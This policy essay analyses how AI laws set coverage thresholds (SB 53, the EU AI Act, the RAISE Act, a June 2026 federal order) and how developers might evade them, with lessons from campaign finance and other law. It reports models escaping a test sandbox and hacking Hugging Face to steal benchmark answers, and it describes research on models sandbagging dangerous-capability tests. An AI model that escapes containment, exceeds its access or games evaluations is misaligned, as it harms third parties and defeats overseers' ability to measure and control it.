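The most serious objection is that dangerous models may not stay expensive. If the cost of building a model with given abilities halved each year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years. Dozens of companies might then be able to build it without coming near the trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think the leading developers would still need special rules, because the newest dangers would appear in those developers' systems first. For risky systems behind the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They think a second set of rules might work if only a few firms could build such systems. If many firms could, Ball and Ramakrishnan would favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

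## Are capability triggers harder to game, or only vaguer?

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and compute, revenue and spending are all proxies for that. A capability trigger tests it directly. Suppose a law covered every model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and use them to break in. A developer could not escape the law by distilling the model from a larger one or by keeping its sales low. It would have to build a model without this ability, which is the result lawmakers want.

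Capability triggers are therefore harder to avoid by engineering, but they leave more room to avoid a duty through the wording of the threshold, the choice of tests and private negotiation. They are also vaguer, and in 2026 American officials delayed several leading models without publishing their criteria.

### Why capability is hard to measure

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can only test the model's abilities once the model exists. By then it has spent most of the money. Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, may also start too late. ARI points out that a model used only inside a company can reach a dangerous level before any such model is available to the public.

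The result also depends on how many tries the testers give the model. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 7 percent chance of solving each task on any one try. It would solve about 7 percent of the tasks with one try at each, far below the threshold, but about 52 percent (1 − 0.93^10) with ten tries at each, enough for the law to cover it.

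Real tests show a similar effect. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that its three GPT-5.6 models did better on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when they reasoned for longer. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest model, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack. It did not complete an attack on its own "under the conditions tested", but an attacker may work under better ones.

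Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers have shown that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that someone can prompt or train a model to do badly on chosen dangerous tasks while it scores normally on others. A dishonest developer could use such methods to keep a model below a capability trigger, and even an honest one might get a misleadingly low score without knowing it.

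Lawmakers also need a test that everyone accepts, and some abilities have no such test. Whoever chooses the test then has a lot of influence over which models the law covers.

### Who sets the threshold?

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own capability thresholds. The law uses compute and revenue to decide which companies fall into that category. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer knows what its threshold means because it wrote it. It can also change the threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

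This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework to stop training if a model passes a particular hacking test, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass and both companies keep training, only the first company has clearly broken its promise. ARI objects to this arrangement and wants the government to write minimum standards, with advice from developers.

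The EU AI Act uses a public definition that officials apply. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold moves whenever a rival releases a more capable model. Officials can consider a list of indicators, including a model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. A developer knows that 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that its model qualifies. Below that figure, it has to guess how the Commission would weigh the indicators when deciding whether to designate the model.

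The American federal approach is the least public. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

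The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The text counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

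Developers can know very little about this threshold in advance. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for the government to answer, and provides for sharing test results only "as appropriate". Developers therefore have little basis for challenging a decision. The order also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights.

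| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | Order of June 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the capability threshold | Each large frontier developer | Legislators, with the Commission applying it | The director of the NSA |
| What a developer can know in advance | The full wording | The definition, the indicators and the 10^25 presumption | That the tests concern hacking |
| What a developer can influence | The wording, the tests and how to read the results | Its compute and the evidence it gives officials | Whether to take part, when to submit a model, and whom to lobby |

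Secrecy prevents one kind of gaming, but it also keeps honest developers from knowing where the threshold is. Nvidia could give the H20 a score 1.3 percent below the export limit because the government had published the limit. A developer cannot aim just below a classified threshold, or train a model to do badly on tests the developer has never seen.

Taking part may also carry a legal risk, because a developer that asks whether its model is covered may be helping officials build a case for restricting it. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but WSGR Data Advisor observes that this does not limit export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking abilities is a strong candidate for them.

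### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a developer-written threshold began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating.

The framework calls for special safeguards when a model's cybersecurity risk is high. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law, since California requires developers to follow their frameworks.

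OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and so did not need the extra safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

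As OpenAI interprets them, the safeguards apply only when two conditions are both met. The 2022 chip rule worked the same way, and Nvidia got around it by slowing the links between its chips. OpenAI did not have to change its model to avoid the safeguards, because the second condition came from its interpretation of its own document.

The second condition was also hard to check. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that this evidence could not prove the model lacked the ability, since a weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

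OpenAI handled uncertainty differently for the two conditions. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. On autonomy, it treated the lack of clear evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Both choices may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made them under a framework it wrote itself.

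Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, found the wording unambiguous and thought OpenAI should have changed the framework before the release if it wanted a different rule. This is the strongest criticism, because SB 53 makes such a change easy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about whether it follows it.

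If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI committed a violation, but on OpenAI's reading it had no duty to add the safeguards. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not adopt that approach. It does protect a company's statements about compliance if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, which helps a developer with a plausible reading.

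There is no known official ruling on the dispute. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan's follow-up article in July mentioned no enforcement action.

Sponsors of election ads in the 1990s could choose how to word their ads, but courts had already written the test that applied to them. Under SB 53, the company writes the test itself and gets the first chance to interpret it.

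### Did OpenAI cross its own "Critical" line?

The July dispute was about a higher threshold. OpenAI says in its framework that it will halt development of a model that reaches "Critical" risk until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

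On June 26 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was below this line. In July it disclosed that Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to meet the definition, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. But Johnston saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not include the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

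The incident shows that a result "under the conditions tested" may reveal little about what models will do elsewhere. It also shows that a score can be too high as well as too low, since a model that steals the answers will look more capable than it is. It does not prove that the June tests were wrong, because a stronger model took part in the attack.

OpenAI's February argument would be harder to use for these models because they reportedly worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. Capability thresholds have an advantage over the magic words because a dramatic event can discredit a narrow reading. But in this case, the evidence came only after the models had attacked another company.

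### Why California dropped "similar or greater performance"

Two years earlier, California's legislators considered a capability test. A 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to show "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a 2024 model above that threshold.

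The second test addressed drift, but it would have covered more developers every year. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves each year. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2030. If the original run cost $100 million, the 2030 run would cost about $1.6 million at the same computing prices. Many small companies could afford that, and each would have to predict before training how its model would score.

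By the summer of 2024, legislators had removed the performance test. The bill then covered new models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This gave developers certainty and small companies an exemption. But Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

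The bill's main duty remained a standard. Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. In August the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, changed this to "reasonable care", the test used in negligence law. Courts would have compared the developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done, partly by comparing its safety plan with those of other companies.

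Anthropic had asked legislators to focus on companies that caused actual catastrophes, because experts were still working out which precautions were best. After the August changes, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts ambiguous. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate these risks. Meta warned that liability would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they cannot control how others use them.

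Supporters replied that negligence law already expects companies to take reasonable care, so the new duty would change less than opponents feared. Nobody could test either prediction because the veto kept the duty from ever applying. The debate over SB 1047 therefore shows what developers said a vague duty would do, but gives no evidence that they gave up any releases.

### Which releases did the government hold up?

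The 2026 federal reviews provide better evidence, because they affected real products. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

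Officials were worried about a method that Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and agreed. Officials may have had other information, and they had a sensible reason not to publish a method attackers could copy. But developers could not learn from the directive how strong their safeguards needed to be.

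Anthropic had also tried to avoid this outcome. Before the launch, it had worked with the US government and other testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, but Anthropic did not learn from this work what officials would accept.

OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on June 26, to about 20 customers at the government's request. Gizmodo reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had advised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off. The public got the model on July 9, after the Commerce Department's AI testing center ran more tests and the department approved the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay*.

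| Model | Effect | Dates in 2026 | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Unavailable to everyone | June 12 to about July 1 | Export control directive |
| Mythos 5 | Unavailable, then restored to more than 100 American companies and agencies | June 12 to June 26 | Same directive |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited to about 20 customers | June 26 to July 9 | Government request |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | Six-week delay | Announced in November | Anthropic's own decision |

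Counting the last delay as an effect of federal review would overstate what officials did. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and might wait longer if they were not good enough by January. Researchers also have difficulty attributing delays to regulation in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies, notes that some models arrived late or not at all, and treats the role of regulation as a question to investigate.

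There may have been other federal delays. In August ARI claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified criteria". The public record then showed three affected products, all of which had already been restored or released. In December VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei does not name the models, so some of them may be the ones in the table.

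None of the delays in the table came from the order's voluntary framework, which the government did not finish until August. Officials issued the directive under export control powers, and OpenAI agreed to an informal request. These cases show what happened when officials made decisions without a settled process.

The criteria in the new process are not public. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. By contrast, sponsors could read the FEC's eleven-factor rule, even though it was hard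 to apply.

### Delay is not the same as chill

Three weeks before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order after critics objected that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accepted that reviews could slow releases and let officials favor some companies over others, but thought the security benefits outweighed these risks. They warned that without an order, officials would still get access to models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

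Later events partly bore out both concerns. In the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people said officials were deciding which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*… (Conner, 2026) already called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

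The most extreme prediction did not come true. Anthropic said in June that applying the Fable 5 standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. GPT-5.6 reached the public less than four weeks later. Either officials did not apply that standard to it, or the standard was less strict than Anthropic believed.

None of these delays was a chilling effect, because none came from doubt about whether a law applied. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Anthropic switched off its models because of a binding directive. The directive did not cover American customers, but they lost Fable 5 too because they were hard to separate from foreign users.

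The clearest change in behavior came when the government lifted the controls and Anthropic promised to give officials its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to their concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI also showed officials its plans before launching GPT-5.6, but said that such a process should not become permanent. Justice Kennedy had worried that the FEC's rules would produce the same habit of asking permission.

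Smaller developers may have more reason to be cautious. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the federal framework. A company that has not seen the rules cannot plan for them, and it may be unable to reach the commerce secretary. No case has been documented so far of a small developer canceling a release for this reason. A developer that did would have little reason to announce it, just as few sponsors who dropped an ad in the 1970s went to court.

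## How have drafters tried to stop evasion?

Drafters usually expect people to plan around a bright line, so they add other rules to protect it. They count related people together, look past middlemen to whoever is behind them, back the number with a flexible test, update the number, offer rulings or require audits, and sometimes ban avoidance outright. Campaign finance law has used most of these devices for decades. AI laws have borrowed some of them, but drafters have dropped several of the strongest versions.

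### Counting related actors together

A limit on what one political action committee (PAC) may give means little if the same donor can set up ten. If each PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election, a company with ten PACs can give $50,000. In 1976 Congress closed this gap by making PACs share one limit if the same company, union, person or group had "established or financed or maintained or controlled" them, so the company's ten PACs could give only $5,000 in total.

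The FEC has to use judgment to decide which committees share a numerical contribution limit. It looks at circumstances such as overlapping membership and similar patterns of giving.

Roberts (2014), in *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission*, relied on the rule that PACs controlled by the same people share one contribution limit when the Supreme Court struck down a different limit. The government agreed that the rule had blocked an easy way around the law. Justice Breyer, who dissented, thought the rule would fail against separate supporters with the same aim. In his example, different supporters of a party create 200 PACs. Ten rich donors each give every PAC $10,000 over two years, so each PAC has $100,000 and can give $10,000 to each of the same ten candidates. Each candidate receives $2 million, although a donor could give a candidate only $5,200 directly.

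Roberts replied that an official who could not see the connection between those PACs would have "a head of stone". Breyer answered that PACs do not become affiliated just by backing the same candidates. Neither justice could point to a real scheme on that scale, so although the rule has worked well against single owners with many committees, it is unknown whether it would work against many cooperating owners.

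The state AI laws use the same device when they add an affiliate's revenue to the developer's. But they count only companies linked by control, while the campaign rule applies if any one of its four verbs is met. California's law does not count the revenue of a backer that holds 30 percent of a laboratory's shares and pays for its research but does not run the laboratory. The campaign wording would count it, because the backer "financed" the laboratory. That wording would also cover ordinary investors, so drafters who copied it would need to set a minimum share of the funding.

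Control matters more because the company that sells a model need not be the one that trained it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Suppose the backer licenses the laboratory's model for $200 million a year and earns $3 billion by selling access to it. If neither controls the other, the backer is not a frontier developer and the laboratory is not a large one. (Regulators could still argue that the two had acted in concert to train the model.)

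New York makes it harder for a large developer to move a model quietly to another company. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires the developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes, even if the two-year renewal is not yet due. The rule will not help the state find a company that was never large enough to have to file.

### Looking through intermediaries

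Donors can also evade contribution limits by giving through other people. A person may now give a candidate $3,500 per election, but an employer could ask 20 employees to donate $3,500 each and pay them back, which would deliver $70,000. Federal law forbids this by banning contributions in the name of another person. Prosecutors bring such cases. The writer Dinesh D'Souza pleaded guilty in 2014 to arranging $20,000 in donations to a Senate candidate through other people, and President Trump later pardoned him.

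Such cases are fairly easy to understand because someone lied about where the money came from. The earmarking rule deals with money that moves openly. If a donor gives $10,000 to a party committee and tells it to pass the money to Smith, the law treats the whole sum as a contribution to Smith, which exceeds the limit. The FEC's regulation covers instructions that are "express or implied, oral or written".

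The earmarking rule does not cover a donor who gives no instruction but has good reason to expect the money to reach a particular candidate. A companion regulation covers part of this gap. Someone who has already given to a candidate may not give to a committee that supports the candidate if they know that a substantial portion of the gift will go to the same campaign.

Knowledge has been hard to prove. Breyer identified nine FEC cases since 2000 involving this regulation, and in eight of them the agency did not find the necessary knowledge. In one of those eight, seven people had given both to a candidate and to a PAC that supplied 86 percent of the candidate's financing. Roberts suggested that the donors in the eight cases may have been innocent, and noted that most of the alleged excess contributions were $5,000 or less.

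The clues in the ninth case were unusually obvious. The donors were the parents-in-law of one candidate and the son of another, and they had given through a network of PACs run by a single consulting firm, Triad Management Services, which Senate Democrats had linked to the Yellowtail ad.

New York's legislators tried a look-through rule for AI that did not depend on what anyone knew. The March 2025 draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model to include any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model". A developer therefore could not escape the definition by training a small model on a frontier model's outputs.

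That draft had no minimum size. A comment under Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an intern at a hedge fund who spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling Meta's Behemoth model. If the teacher were above 10^26 operations, the intern's experiment would count as a frontier model too. (Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth was below that line, but the problem would arise with any teacher above it.)

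The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 covered a distilled model only if its "compute cost exceeds five million dollars", as Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows. At about $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. Even if distillation cut the necessary compute tenfold, which is close to the largest reported saving, a distilled model below the floor would only match an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The floor therefore excluded little that the main threshold would have covered.

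It would have become less safe as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $25 million, a developer could train a student model with 2 × 10^25 operations for $5 million. With the same tenfold saving, that student could match a model trained with twice the threshold amount.

The clause also had a larger weakness, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that specialized in distillation and spent $6 million on each student model would have needed 17 of them to pass that total. Legislators had wanted to cover companies such as DeepSeek, but this wording probably would not have done so. Officials would also have had to show which teacher model a student had learned from, and a developer can train on another company's outputs without announcing it.

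A different kind of look-through rule stops a company from using its corporate structure to escape paying for harm. Suppose a group puts its AI training in a subsidiary that leases its computers and has no other assets. If the subsidiary's model causes $1 billion in damage, the state can win its case and collect almost nothing. California's SB 1047 directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies pay if they had taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the resulting structure stood in the way of recovering penalties or damages.

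Courts can already pierce the corporate veil, but they rarely do. A clause in SB 1047 would have required them to do so whenever its two conditions were met. But the clause applied only after someone had broken the rules, so it would not have brought any new developer under the law.

Neither the clauses on corporate structures nor those on distillation survived. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's bill began with a similar clause on corporate structures, but the March 2026 rewrite has neither that clause nor the one on distillation. The federal FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation either.

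### A flexible test behind the number

Congress wrote a back-up standard into the 2002 campaign law, but only in case courts rejected the bright line. The European Union's AI Act uses its number and its standard at the same time, so a developer that avoids the number still has to think about the standard. Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII set out how this works:

1. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
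2. The provider can argue in its notification that this model is an exception, because its specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission decides whether the provider has backed up the argument well enough. If not, the model keeps its classification.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
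5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months, but it must offer new reasons. If it loses, it has to wait another six months to ask again.

For step 4, Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The criterion on business reach has its own bright line. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

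Suppose a company uses distillation to build a strong model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and offers it to 12,000 European businesses. California's law would not cover the model because it is so far below the compute threshold. In Europe, the Commission could presume a high market impact, consider the model's benchmark results as well, and designate it as a model with systemic risk. Saving compute without giving up capability therefore does less to help a developer avoid regulation in Europe than in the American states.

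A developer that keeps its model below the line still avoids having to persuade the Commission that the model is safe enough to exempt. The Commission must instead learn about the model without a notification and make the case for designating it. The developer might sell the model for months before that happens.

The flexible test also brings back some of the uncertainty that the numerical threshold was meant to remove, though a small company with modest benchmark scores has little reason to worry. It is too early to know how often the Commission will designate models below the threshold, or whether developers will change their plans because of that possibility.

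### Updating the number

Campaign finance law shows that a fixed dollar threshold can change in effect as costs rise. In 1974 Congress capped a person's contributions to a candidate at $1,000 per election. The cap stayed there for 28 years while campaigns became more expensive, until the 2002 Act doubled it and tied it to inflation. It is now $3,500. But Congress never adjusted the threshold of $1,000 in yearly spending or fundraising that can make a group a political committee. That sum bought more than six times as much in 1974 as it does today, so the threshold now covers much smaller groups.

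A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep building bigger ones, but it also misses more of the dangerous models because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. An official who wants to keep the law focused on a few leading companies would raise the threshold, while one who wants to keep covering the same capability would lower it.

The European Commission can do either. It amends the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to amending the threshold.

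California's legislators considered a similar power and dropped it. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. If legislators adopted one in an ordinary bill that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation.

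Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision.

The table shows why the direction matters. It assumes that a dangerous capability takes 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and that better methods halve that number each year.

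| Year | Compute needed | Threshold stays at 10^26 | Threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 in 2027 | Threshold halves every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 3.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2027 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2028 | 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2030 | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A fixed threshold stops covering the model in 2028, and a rising one stops covering it a year earlier. Only the falling threshold continues to cover it, but by 2030 that threshold would be about 6 × 10^24, an amount of compute that costs roughly $6 million at today's prices. Many companies could afford that, so the threshold would also cover their models, most of which would presumably be harmless.

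This drawback is the best argument for a power that only raises thresholds. A small developer would know that no official could extend the law to it by regulation. Allowing only increases also makes sense for the revenue test, because inflation lowers the real value of a fixed threshold. At 3 percent inflation, $50 million in ten years will buy about what $37 million buys now.

Barring the official from lowering the threshold makes much less sense for compute. The bill tells the official to choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and to take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Greater algorithmic efficiency will often be a reason to lower the threshold. An official who concluded that dangerous models now needed only 5 × 10^25 operations could publish the finding and ask Congress to act.

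### Advance rulings and audits

An advance ruling tells someone whether a plan is legal before they carry it out. The FEC must normally answer a request for an advisory opinion within 60 days. It then cannot punish anyone who follows the opinion in good faith, whether they are the person who asked or someone else whose plan is the same in every important respect.

People have used this process heavily. In *Citizens United*, Justice Kennedy counted 1,771 advisory opinions since 1975, or about one a week. The process makes plans public before anyone spends the money, which helps officials see where the law's limits are starting to fail.

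But an advisory opinion can also spread a lawful way around a rule. In July 2010, a group called Commonsense Ten asked the FEC whether it could take unlimited contributions, including from corporations and unions, if it spent the money independently of candidates. The FEC agreed that recent court rulings allowed this, and other groups could rely on the same answer. The opinion helped establish super PACs.

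None of the three state AI laws gives developers a comparable right to a binding answer. The voluntary review in President Trump's June 2026 order is the closest American equivalent, but it does not protect a developer from later restrictions.

AI lawmakers have relied more on audits, such as the yearly ones that Illinois will require from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally to check whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks. It would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

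These audits can expose violations, but they can't do much about avoidance, because they apply only to developers already above the thresholds. If a company reports 9.9 × 10^25 operations, no auditor checks whether it left out a reinforcement learning run. Nor does an auditor check whether a company stayed below the revenue threshold by interpreting "affiliate" in its own favor.

Campaign finance law has a similar gap. The FEC audits committees that have registered with it, mostly when their reports look wrong. In 1979, Congress took away its power to pick committees for audit at random. A group that never registers because it believes the law doesn't cover it will not face a routine audit. The FEC usually learns about such a group from a complaint, as it did with Citizens for Reform.

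### Banning avoidance itself

The most direct method is an anti-avoidance clause, which requires officials to ignore any arrangement made to stay outside a rule. Other areas of law with numerical thresholds have long used these clauses.

American merger law, for example, requires companies to notify the government before completing a deal above a certain size, currently a little over $130 million. Under Rule 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

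In 2016 Canon agreed to buy Toshiba's medical equipment business for $6.1 billion. Toshiba wanted the money before the end of its financial year, which left no time for the waiting period. The companies therefore arranged for a new, nominally independent company to take the voting shares for a trivial price, while Canon paid the $6.1 billion for an option to acquire them later. Canon had not yet formally bought any voting shares, but American officials looked at the substance of the deal and concluded that Canon had bought the business. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in 2019 to settle the case.

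The clause worked in that officials did not have to accept the paperwork. It was weaker as a deterrent, because the two payments came to less than 0.1 percent of the price.

Banking law goes further and makes avoidance a crime. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid the reports by making three deposits of $9,000, so Congress banned splitting transactions to evade the reports. The ban applies even if each deposit would be legal by itself and the money was obtained legally.

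Such clauses depend heavily on what people know and intend, as the history of this ban shows. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

Tax officials then seized the bank accounts of many small businesses that took in a lot of cash and had kept their deposits under $10,000. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reported that the money came from legal sources in 91 percent of the sampled cases. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A shopkeeper who reads about such cases might worry about depositing $9,500 from one week's sales, so even a system built on a bright line can have a chilling effect.

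The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a clause closer to what an AI law might use. One of its tests is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with 60 million could split its service into two apps with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" services to get around the thresholds, and it lets the Commission designate the company anyway. The first companies designated, in 2023, included Alphabet, Apple and Meta, which were too large for splitting to be practical, so the clause has had little testing on companies near the thresholds.

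None of the four frontier AI laws appears to contain a general anti-avoidance clause. The EU's power to designate models has some of the same effect, but designation depends on what a model can do and how widely people use it, not on why its developer stayed under the threshold. The three state laws contain nothing similar.

Such a clause would help most where a developer had changed only the form of what it did. If a group split a training project in half between two companies, officials could add the halves together. If a laboratory had a backer hold back $50 million in fees until January to keep the year's revenue under $500 million, officials could still count the money toward that year.

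An anti-evasion clause would help much less with distillation and other ways of saving compute than with sham arrangements. If a developer trains a strong model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that count is accurate and the developer has disguised nothing. Officials could only ask whether the developer would have used more compute without the law, and that question may have no clear answer. A clause broad enough to cover these cases would make coverage depend on motive, and a cautious developer might avoid an efficient method in case officials later called it evasion.

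### How many safeguards will courts allow?

The Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can go in adding campaign finance rules to prevent evasion of existing ones. It objects that each new safeguard restricts more political activity while preventing less corruption.

Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, gave to 16 federal candidates in the 2012 elections and wanted to give $1,776 each to 12 more. None of these gifts would have exceeded the limit for a single candidate. But Congress had also capped the total a person could give, to stop donors from sending extra money to a favorite candidate through other committees. For 2013 and 2014, the cap on gifts to all candidates was $48,600, so a donor could give nine candidates the maximum of $5,200 and a tenth only $1,800.

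The Court struck down the overall cap in 2014 by five votes to four. In the main opinion, Roberts asked why a tenth candidate would be corrupted by $1,801 if the first nine could safely take $5,200 each. The government could only answer that the cap prevented circumvention. Roberts pointed out that the limit per candidate was already a precaution, because few contributions are bribes. The overall cap added a second precaution to protect the first, and he wrote that this "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis approach" required particular care in checking whether the law fit its purpose.

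Roberts concluded that it did not. The cap stopped every gift above the total, although very few were likely to reach a favored candidate indirectly. Congress could have dealt with those few more precisely, for example by restricting transfers between party committees or tightening the earmarking rule.

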